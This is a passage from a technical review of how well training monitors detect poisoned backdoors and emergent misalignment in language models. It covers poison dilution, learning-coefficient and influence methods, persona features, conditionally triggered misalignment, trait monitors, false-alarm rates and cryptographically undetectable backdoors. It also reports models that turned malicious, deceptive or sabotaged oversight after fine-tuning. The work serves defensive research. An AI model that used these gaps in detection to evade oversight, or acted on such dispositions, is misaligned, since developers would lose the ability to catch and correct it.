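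| Backdoor and number of training examples | Model | Triggered prompts that worked | Best representation test | Correlation with trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1,024 | Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Simple, 1,024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Simple, 4,096 | Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Simple, 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, 16,384 | Gemma 2 2B | 97% | 0.76 | 0.982 |
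| Disguised, 16,384 | Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 0.91 | 1.000 |

The first two rows matter most for monitoring because they show the method working while the model was still learning the backdoor. About 205 of the 1,024 examples were triggered, close to the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used. However, triggered examples made up 20% of the data, and 50% for the disguised backdoor. The team also excluded triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed, so the scores measure detection of a behavior that is already active.

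All of these backdoors produce the same short answer, and the loss on that answer might respond differently to perturbations just because it is short and fixed. A separate test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The team used a model that judges arithmetic statements differently depending on which of two characters it speaks for. Both characters answer only "True" or "False", but one follows a wrong rule for addition. Given trusted examples from only the other character, a variant of the method separated the two perfectly.

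The formula for the correlation doesn't include the poison fraction, so in principle a triggered prompt could stand out just as clearly whether the backdoor came from 20% of the data or from two documents in a million, as long as the model had learned it equally well. Keenan and colleagues varied the fraction in image networks but didn't test small fractions in language models.

At a 5% poison fraction, the best proposed online method, which scores each input as it arrives, had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competing defense. At 0.1%, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The rating of an offline version, which also compares all the test inputs with one another, fell from 0.97 at 5% to 0.70 at 0.1%.

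Part of this decline could come from weaker backdoors rather than harder detection, because the rating can't rise far above 0.5 if the attack rarely works before any defense is applied. If the attack initially succeeds 30% of the time, even a perfect defense would score only 0.65. However, the team gave each detector the cutoff that maximized its rating, which a developer without labeled examples couldn't do.

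The offline results also depend on having many triggered inputs to compare. In the CIFAR-10 test, 4,500 of the 9,500 inputs had the trigger, so they could form their own cluster. The team notes that this probably explains part of the offline advantage. A random sample of pretraining documents would contain almost no poisoned ones to cluster.

A trusted set is easier to assemble when poison is rare. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, AUROC for the simplest version of the method fell only from 0.984 to 0.931. At the poison fraction in the 13-billion-parameter run, a random sample of 313 documents, the size of the trusted set for the language models, would have about a 0.05% chance of containing any poison. An ordinary sample of the training data might therefore be clean enough to serve as the trusted set.

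### Learning coefficients for chosen weights or data

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two narrower versions of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the whole training distribution. Researchers can apply both restrictions at once.

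The team estimated the weight-refined LLC for each attention head throughout training, using the same small two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages of training. Heads that ended up with similar functions had similarly shaped LLC curves, and a clustering algorithm could sort the heads by type from the curves alone.

Two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training. When the team computed the LLC using the loss on computer code instead, one head's value was clearly higher, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. To check this, the team disabled each head and found the text on which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, that text contained more punctuation and special characters.

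Computing the LLC on triggered text alone would also remove the dilution. A direction that matters only for poisoned documents would then need a curvature of about 4.6 to add ¼ to the estimate, instead of the 2.9 million calculated earlier for the 13-billion-parameter run. Choosing a component but not the data helps much less, because the loss is still an average over mostly clean text.

The estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss. This could be a bigger problem for triggered text, because training minimizes the loss on the whole mixture, and nearby weights might well give a lower loss on the triggered part. Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates more than the exact values. The ordering might be enough to compare triggered text with ordinary text at one checkpoint, but someone would still have to supply the triggered text.

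### Susceptibilities and influence functions

Two related methods use the same random perturbations to score individual tokens or documents. A susceptibility measures how a component of the network would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the data. Researchers estimate it from how the loss on that token covaries with the component's effect on the average loss. This gives each token one number per attention head.

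Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, show how dilution enters this calculation. If a new data distribution consists of a share 1−ε of the old one and a share ε of a single token in context, the overall susceptibility is

χ = εχ_token

because the contributions from the old data average to zero. For the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter run, ε is about 0.0000016. The value for the token itself, χ_token, doesn't shrink as the token becomes rarer.

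Wang and Murfet also tested whether these scores predict the effects of changing the training data. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the induction mechanism formed earlier when they gave more weight to the tokens that the scores linked to it, and formed later or not at all when they gave those tokens less weight. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something real about learning, although the induction mechanism is a common one.

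In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 clusters, many of which separated tokens by function. For example, asterisks used for multiplication and those used for formatting fell into different clusters. Some clusters contained only 60 or 70 tokens, less than 0.01% of the sample. That share is far below POLCA's limit and only about twice the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' smallest model.

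But the model had probably seen these patterns, such as dashes between phrases, far more often than a few hundred times in training. The sample also contained equal numbers of tokens from 13 sources, which doesn't match their shares of the training data. A random sample of 780,000 tokens from the 13-billion-parameter run would contain about one poisoned token. A developer would need to sample about 37 million tokens, each with its preceding text, to expect 60 poisoned ones.

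*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of a training document on a prompt as the negative covariance between their losses under these perturbations. Keenan and colleagues adapted their detector from this method. A developer who already had a prompt that activated the backdoor could use influence scores to help trace the documents that introduced it.

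Researchers can check influence scores by retraining a model on different subsets of the data and comparing the actual losses with those predicted from the scores. On CIFAR-10, the method's scores did about as well as those from EK-FAC, a leading approximation based on the Hessian. They did worse than EK-FAC's in a fine-tuning test with Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling weights in language models.

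A document's influence can also peak sharply or even change sign when a model moves from one stage to another during training, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. A score from the final checkpoint might therefore miss the documents that mattered when a backdoor formed, and scoring every document at several checkpoints would multiply the computation required.

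By 2026, researchers had tried these methods on models much larger than the early two-layer networks, but there is less evidence at larger sizes. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia-14M stayed recognizable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but clustering the larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters, compared with 510 in the small one. They say nobody has yet demonstrated the approach at frontier scale. Kreer and colleagues applied influence functions to a model with 2.8 billion parameters and found sensible links, such as between "She" and its French translation, "elle". Their method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest models in their speed test, but the test covered only 400 training sequences and did not measure accuracy. The strongest results for large models are the detection results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model,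 but a large share of the fine-tuning data in that case contained the trigger.

### Finding the triggered examples

All of these methods need triggered examples, or others that use the same mechanism, in the data they are applied to. Without them, POLCA has no curves to cluster, a data-refined LLC measures the wrong behavior, and the correlation test has nothing unusual to flag. Trusted examples can serve as a baseline, but they don't activate the backdoor.

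Examples of one backdoor may not help to find another. Keenan and colleagues trained a model with two triggers, each producing its own fixed answer. The two kinds of triggered prompt formed clusters separate from each other and from ordinary prompts. Similarly, the prototypes for harmful fine-tuning failed to recognize a backdoor with a different behavior.

A developer could try to find the trigger by guessing. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so testing every one-token trigger would be easy. But there are about 127 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all would take around 4,000 years at a thousand prompts per second. Guessing close to the trigger might not help much either, because the poisoned Pythia model soon stopped responding to near-copies of it.

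The alternative is to score the training documents, since some of them must contain the trigger. Keenan and colleagues took about 26 seconds to score each prompt on one H100, a high-end AI processor, using the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,000 perturbations. Their image experiments suggest that 250 perturbations may be enough. With 250, if the time grows in proportion to model size, scoring a document with a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 11 seconds. Scoring all 155 million documents would then take one processor about 50 years, or a thousand processors about 19 days.

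This estimate assumes that the documents are about as long as the test prompts, and the actual amount of computation could be higher. Each perturbation requires the model to process every document again, and one pass over the whole training set takes about a third as much computation as the original training run. For a single checkpoint, 250 perturbations therefore take about 83 times as much computation as training the model.

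A detector that raises no false alarms on 313 clean prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 1%. At that rate, a detector run on 155 million documents would flag about 1.5 million clean ones, or some 6,000 for every poisoned document. An AUROC close to 1 on a few hundred prompts therefore can't show whether a detector is accurate enough for a search of this size.

Running a faster test first would reduce both problems. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast monitor to select suspicious inputs and running their slower method only on those. If the first test kept one document in a thousand, the correlation test would take one processor about 19 days, and a 1% false-alarm rate would leave about 1,500 clean documents to read. But the first test would have to keep the poisoned documents. A filter for unusually high losses would probably keep gibberish, but it could discard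 fluent poisoned documents before the more sensitive test was run on them.

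## What a training monitor can catch of dangerous dispositions

Scoring single examples works only if a developer has some idea which examples to score. Developmental interpretability, a research program that studies how structure forms inside a network as it trains, aims to show developers which points in training to examine. Its founders drew on singular learning theory, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is one of their main tools.

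### Why sudden changes matter

Proponents argue that gradual changes are easier to handle than sudden ones. If a model becomes slightly more deceptive at each checkpoint, developers can notice the trend and extrapolate it. A sudden change leaves no trend to follow, so proponents expect most of the risk to come from sudden, unwanted changes in a model's capabilities or values. A detector for such changes could show developers which checkpoints to test most carefully and perhaps when to stop a run.

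Behavioral tests may not be enough to catch a dangerous disposition. Two models can answer every test identically and still behave differently on other inputs, and developers may not want to try some inputs on a model they don't yet trust. A measure computed from the weights, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), could reveal a difference that the tests miss. Two models with different LLCs differ in some important way, but models with equal LLCs aren't necessarily the same, so a flat LLC curve is no evidence that nothing dangerous has formed.

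One objection is that dangerous capabilities may not arrive suddenly. In grokking, for example, the part of the network that has learned the general rule may strengthen steadily. Proponents reply that they don't expect every dangerous capability to arrive suddenly, but they start with those that do because nobody can anticipate them. They add that a component can strengthen steadily while its effect on the model's behavior changes abruptly.

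This is a reasonable way to set research priorities, but it leaves slow changes to other methods. It also doesn't show that a sudden change in behavior will produce a sudden change in a whole-model statistic. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to find transitions in abilities that affect a large part of text. The 250-document backdoors also appeared fairly abruptly, but by the earlier estimate they changed the mean loss by only a few millionths of a nat.

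### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Unlike a backdoor, some dangerous dispositions might affect much of what a model does. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

The whole fine-tuning dataset taught the narrow behavior, so clean data wouldn't have diluted a whole-model statistic. If such statistics can detect a dangerous disposition at all, this should be one of the easiest cases.

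In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so with both random seeds, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters.

For the open models, the team also tested checkpoints during training. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model learned 93.3% of the skill in the first 8 of 40 steps, while its alignment hardly changed. Its alignment then fell sharply. A statistic that mainly follows task learning would therefore have changed mostly before the dangerous behavior was measurable.

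The real gap may be smaller, because the team treated a checkpoint as safe until its difference from the secure-code copy was statistically significant, and a slight change could have begun earlier. The measured misalignment rate also depends on the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley's group found a rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

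Arnold and Lörch reported a similar order of events in 2025. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for about 3% of the total change in behavior and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Even with no clean data in the mixture, a measure of overall change would mainly reflect the other 97%.

Training loss carries some information about misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several narrow datasets and found that misalignment usually increased as training loss fell, but in some runs the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, looking for a run that learned the narrow data equally well but became less misaligned. They found no meaningful difference, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions.

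A developer who knows that a dataset is harmful could therefore use the loss to judge how far the damage has gone. But the loss falls in the same way when a model learns from a harmless dataset, so it can't show whether the dataset is harmful.

### Gradient peaks and turning weights

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a more promising signal in 2025. They fine-tuned a model using only a rank-1 LoRA adapter and found a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behavior. During the transition, the gradient norm peaked and the direction of the adapter's weights rotated. Again, all of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

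Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether these signals were reliable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence of safe, risky, then safe advice. To measure rotation at step t, they subtracted the weight vector at step t from the vectors five steps earlier and five steps later, then computed the cosine between the two differences. A straight path gives −1, and a complete reversal gives +1.

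The cosine jumped at about step 200 in the first phase, but misalignment didn't change with it. There was no such jump when the team later made the model misaligned again. The cosine rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

The gradient norm peaked at about step 200 too, but the team considered that peak spurious. It also jumped at about steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched datasets. A developer watching it could have noticed that the data had changed, but could not have told whether the change was dangerous.

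Rao and colleagues also found that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, which had distorted their behavioral results. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and later harmful training had little effect. Once the team matched the lengths, they could make the realigned model misaligned again. The difference in length may also have affected the gradient norm, since averaging over more tokens reduces noise.

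This study shows that neither signal is reliable enough to use without checking it in each new setting. It used only one model and eight behavioral questions, so it doesn't refute the earlier result in its original setting.

### Internal features at low doses

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internal signals rather than its overall loss or weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these signals into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after harmful fine-tuning.

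One feature, which the team called the toxic persona, was most active on text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so the feature helps cause the behavior.

The team then varied the share of bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared in their tests at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The toxic persona became substantially more active at 5%, when no misalignment appeared in the tests.

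Wang and colleagues compared finished models trained on different data mixtures. They found that the feature appeared at a smaller share of bad data than misalignment did, but this doesn't show that it would give early warning during training. The models trained on 5% bad data might never have become misaligned by the same test, however long training continued.

Still, the comparison suggests that an internal feature can reveal a change that ordinary tests miss. Another example is a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

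A 5% dose is 300 examples, close to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, but it is about 31,000 times the poisoned share of the data in the 13-billion-parameter run. The team also knew what misalignment looked like when they chose the feature. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. A reviewer could examine 100 features by hand, but the team didn't test whether someone could identify the dangerous ones without the behavioral results.

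*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play to get around its rules), and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature for the assistant persona lost the most activity in misaligned models, and that strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%. A monitor could watch for a fall in this feature as well as a rise in the toxic one.

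OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) proposes developing such methods into an early-warning system for training, as a research goal rather than a description of how the company monitors its own runs. The system would rely on internal features, not the loss, curvature or LLC. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was unusually easy. They already knew which behavior to look for, an automated grader could recognize it, and they compared models before and after a short fine-tuning run.

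### How dilution can hide a disposition behind a trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why a feature might react when behavioral tests find nothing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%.

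Mixtures with only 5% insecure code still produced some misalignment when the prompt had this format. The toxic persona may therefore have become active at 5% in the OpenAI experiments because the model had become misaligned in a context the tests didn't cover. The two sets of experiments used different harmless data, so this link is only a possibility.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models on a mix of harmless and poisonous recipes in which only the poisonous ones contained fish. Whether 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, the models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But GPT-4o trained on the 20% mix gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was on a road trip. This model was also as accurate as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

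These triggers arose unintentionally. The harmless examples taught the model to behave well in most contexts, but it still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the harmful examples. When harmful data is mixed with clean data, as it realistically would be, a disposition that would otherwise be broad can therefore become much more like a backdoor. This removes much of the advantage that a broad disposition seemed to offer for monitoring.

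Training on clean data afterwards didn't reliably remove misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Some of the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Developers who know what is in their fine-tuning data can write test questions that resemble each part of it, which is much easier than guessing an arbitrary trigger such as a random three-token string. Doing this for all the text in a pretraining dataset would be difficult, though. The tests would also need to cover individual cases, because on some questions misalignment became less frequent as the share of insecure code increased, even though the average across questions rose.

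### Monitoring along known traits

A monitor can also track traits that developers already care about. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to character traits. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues built a monitor from seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence.

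To find each direction, they gave the original model five instructions that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, each with the same 30 questions. The direction was the difference between the model's average internal signals under the two sets of instructions. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average signal had moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model used these seven numbers to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

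The team fitted a separate predictor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on four datasets. They then tested the predictors on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. At 217 of those checkpoints, the actual rate of misaligned answers was above 6%. The table compares the trait monitor with predictors based on other statistics.

| Statistic | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
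|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Norm of the change in internal signals | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| LoRA update norm, separately by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| LoRA update norm, all layers combined | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

This is one of the most direct comparisons of whole-model and targeted statistics for a dangerous disposition. The training loss did better than chance but missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints, probably because the typical loss varies between datasets, so the same value can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer relationship because they examined each combination of model and dataset separately.

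Even simple norms had AUROCs above 0.93, both for the change in internal signals and for the layer-by-layer updates. When most of the data pushes the model in a harmful direction, as in the TRACE experiments, the size of the change alone can be informative.

The size of the change alone can still be misleading. Two runs of the Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The other trait measurements helped distinguish the two runs.

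Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or safe answers. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the internal signals 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but raised the predicted misalignment only 21% as much. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. The monitor was therefore responding to what the answers contained, not merely to a change in the model from training.

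The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs on the three original test datasets, it raised the alarm before the behavior passed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with measurements ten steps apart. The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less computation per checkpoint than a full behavioral test.

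The low false-alarm rate partly depends on the choice of predictor. Another standard predictor, using the same seven measurements, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. The monitor also needs dangerous examples for calibration. When the team removed both the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports dataset from calibration, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

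Changing the model could hurt detection even more. Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration didn't fix this. A developer who first installs the monitor after a dangerous disposition has formed could therefore be measuring changes from a baseline that already includes it.

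Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors. Their neutral prompts wouldn't contain an arbitrary trigger, so the monitor could detect a backdoor only if it also changed the model's internal signals on ordinary prompts. The toxic persona results suggest this is possible when 5% of the data is bad, but nobody has shown it at the fractions found in pretraining.

Fixed trait directions could also become outdated as training changes the model. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the weight directions most important for alignment rotate during fine-tuning, so changes that were safe at first can become dangerous. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an honesty direction found in the original Llama-3.3-70B still worked after harmful fine-tuning. Steering the misaligned model along that direction raised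 its honesty score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%. The results are compatible because the first concerns directions in the weights and the second concerns directions in the internal signals. Neither shows whether a direction would remain useful through months of pretraining.

### A hundred false alarms

Even a good monitor raises many false alarms if it makes enough measurements. Suppose a developer computes ten statistics at each of 1,000 checkpoints and sets every threshold so that a clean model exceeds it 1% of the time. That makes 10,000 tests and about 100 false alarms in a clean run. If a dangerous transition causes one more alarm, that alarm will be one of about 101.

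This doesn't include harmless transitions, such as the changes of state in the clean Pythia runs. If the ten statistics were independent, about 96 checkpoints would have at least one false alarm. If they rise and fall together, fewer checkpoints would have false alarms, but each of those would have several, which could look like strong confirmation.

The developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate for each test from 1% to 0.01% to expect only one false alarm per run. If the noise is normal, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations, so a real shift must be about 60% larger to reach it. Checking the new threshold directly would also take a lot of compute. Ten complete clean runs would give 10,000 measurements of each statistic, and only one would be expected to exceed the threshold. Because neighboring checkpoints aren't independent, those measurements would be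 less informative than 10,000 independent ones.

The trait monitor flagged no checkpoints in the 12 test runs that stayed below 6% misalignment. With only 12 runs, though, the true false-alarm rate for such runs could be as high as about 22% per run, at 95% confidence. All five of the monitor's false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been early warnings.

A threshold can also be so high that the monitor never raises an alarm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one statistic, the fraction of a gradient's squared length that lies in a set of directions associated with misalignment. An obvious rule is to raise an alarm when this fraction reaches twice the value expected for a random gradient.

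Suppose a monitor measures the fraction of a gradient's squared length that lies in a set of k directions, out of a much larger number, and raises an alert when that fraction reaches twice its average. For a random gradient, the standard deviation of the fraction is about √(2/k) times its average. With 20,000 directions, this is 1% of the average, so the alert threshold is 100 standard deviations above the average. The monitor might therefore miss a change that is easy to measure. The paper recommends comparing the result with a distribution of values that the statistic can take, which researchers can generate by shuffling the data.

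False alarms would matter less if developers could check them easily. Nghiem and colleagues intend their monitor to trigger a fuller behavioral test, and a large developer would have the resources to run 100 of these. But the test may find nothing even when the alarm is right. Most of Dubiński's conditionally misaligned models would have passed a test that used standard questions. After dozens of alarms followed by clean tests, developers would have good reason to ignore the monitor.

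### Measuring a monitor's limit

Developers could measure a monitor's sensitivity by planting a behavior in different fractions of the training data. They might train some models on data that is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% poisoned, and others on clean data. They would set the alarm threshold using only the clean runs, then find the smallest fraction at which the monitor detects the behavior in, say, 80% of runs.

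Tests of a monitor should vary the number of poisoned documents separately from their fraction of the training data, as Souly and colleagues did. Otherwise, a monitor might appear to fail at a low fraction only because the model saw too few poisoned documents to learn the behavior.

Comparing several poisoned fractions would also show how a statistic loses sensitivity. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 60 when 10% of the data is poisoned. The table shows how the ratio would change under three simple rules.

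| Poison fraction | Signal proportional to the square of the fraction | Signal proportional to the fraction | Signal depends only on whether the model learned the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 0.00006 | 0.06 | 60 |

With a detection threshold of 3, the smallest detectable fraction would be about 2.2% under the first rule and 0.5% under the second. Under the third, the monitor would detect the behavior at any fraction from which the model learned it. By the earlier arguments, the mean loss should follow the second rule if side effects on clean text are negligible, and an update norm could follow the first. An experiment like this could determine which rule curvature follows.

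The comparison would need harmless controls as well as clean runs. Some models should train on the same triggers paired with normal answers, as in the experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Others should learn an equally rare but harmless behavior. If the monitor reacts just as strongly to these control models, it can detect a rare change but not whether that change is dangerous.

Three seeds per condition would be too few to show that a monitor is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of clean runs cause a false alarm, developers would need 59 clean runs without one. To show with the same confidence that the monitor detects at least 80% of poisoned runs, they would need it to detect 14 out of 14. Using small models or continuing from a shared checkpoint would make the runs cheaper, but developers would then have to assume that the results carry over to larger models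 and complete training runs.

Planted behaviors may also be a poor guide to dispositions that arise naturally. In the trait experiments, a monitor calibrated on the wrong kinds of examples missed most of the dangerous checkpoints. Developers could keep some types of behavior out of calibration and use them only for the final test, to better estimate how well the monitor detects unfamiliar types. The measured limit would still apply only to behaviors reasonably similar to the planted ones.

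### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Calibration can't overcome every limit. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used two kinds of construction to prove that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The first adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a classifier. Anyone with the secret key can alter an input so that it passes the check and changes the classifier's answer. Without the key, no one can efficiently find an input on which the modified classifier differs from the original by trying inputs. Someone who can inspect the network might still find the added check.

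The second backdoor is harder to detect but applies only to certain simple models, whose first layer stays fixed at random values while training adjusts only the last. The trainer draws those values from a special distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the ordinary one, so even someone with all the weights and training data can't tell that the model has a backdoor. For these models, no efficiently computable statistic, whole-model or targeted, would reveal it.

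These proofs matter most to someone who receives a model from a trainer they don't trust. Both constructions require the trainer to design the backdoor around a secret, and gradient descent is very unlikely to produce such a design by accident. In the second construction, the trainer tampers with the random numbers before training and then trains honestly, so an auditor who repeated every update would find nothing wrong unless they also supplied the random numbers. A developer who trains their own model already controls those numbers, and an attacker who can only add documents to the training data can't use this construction.
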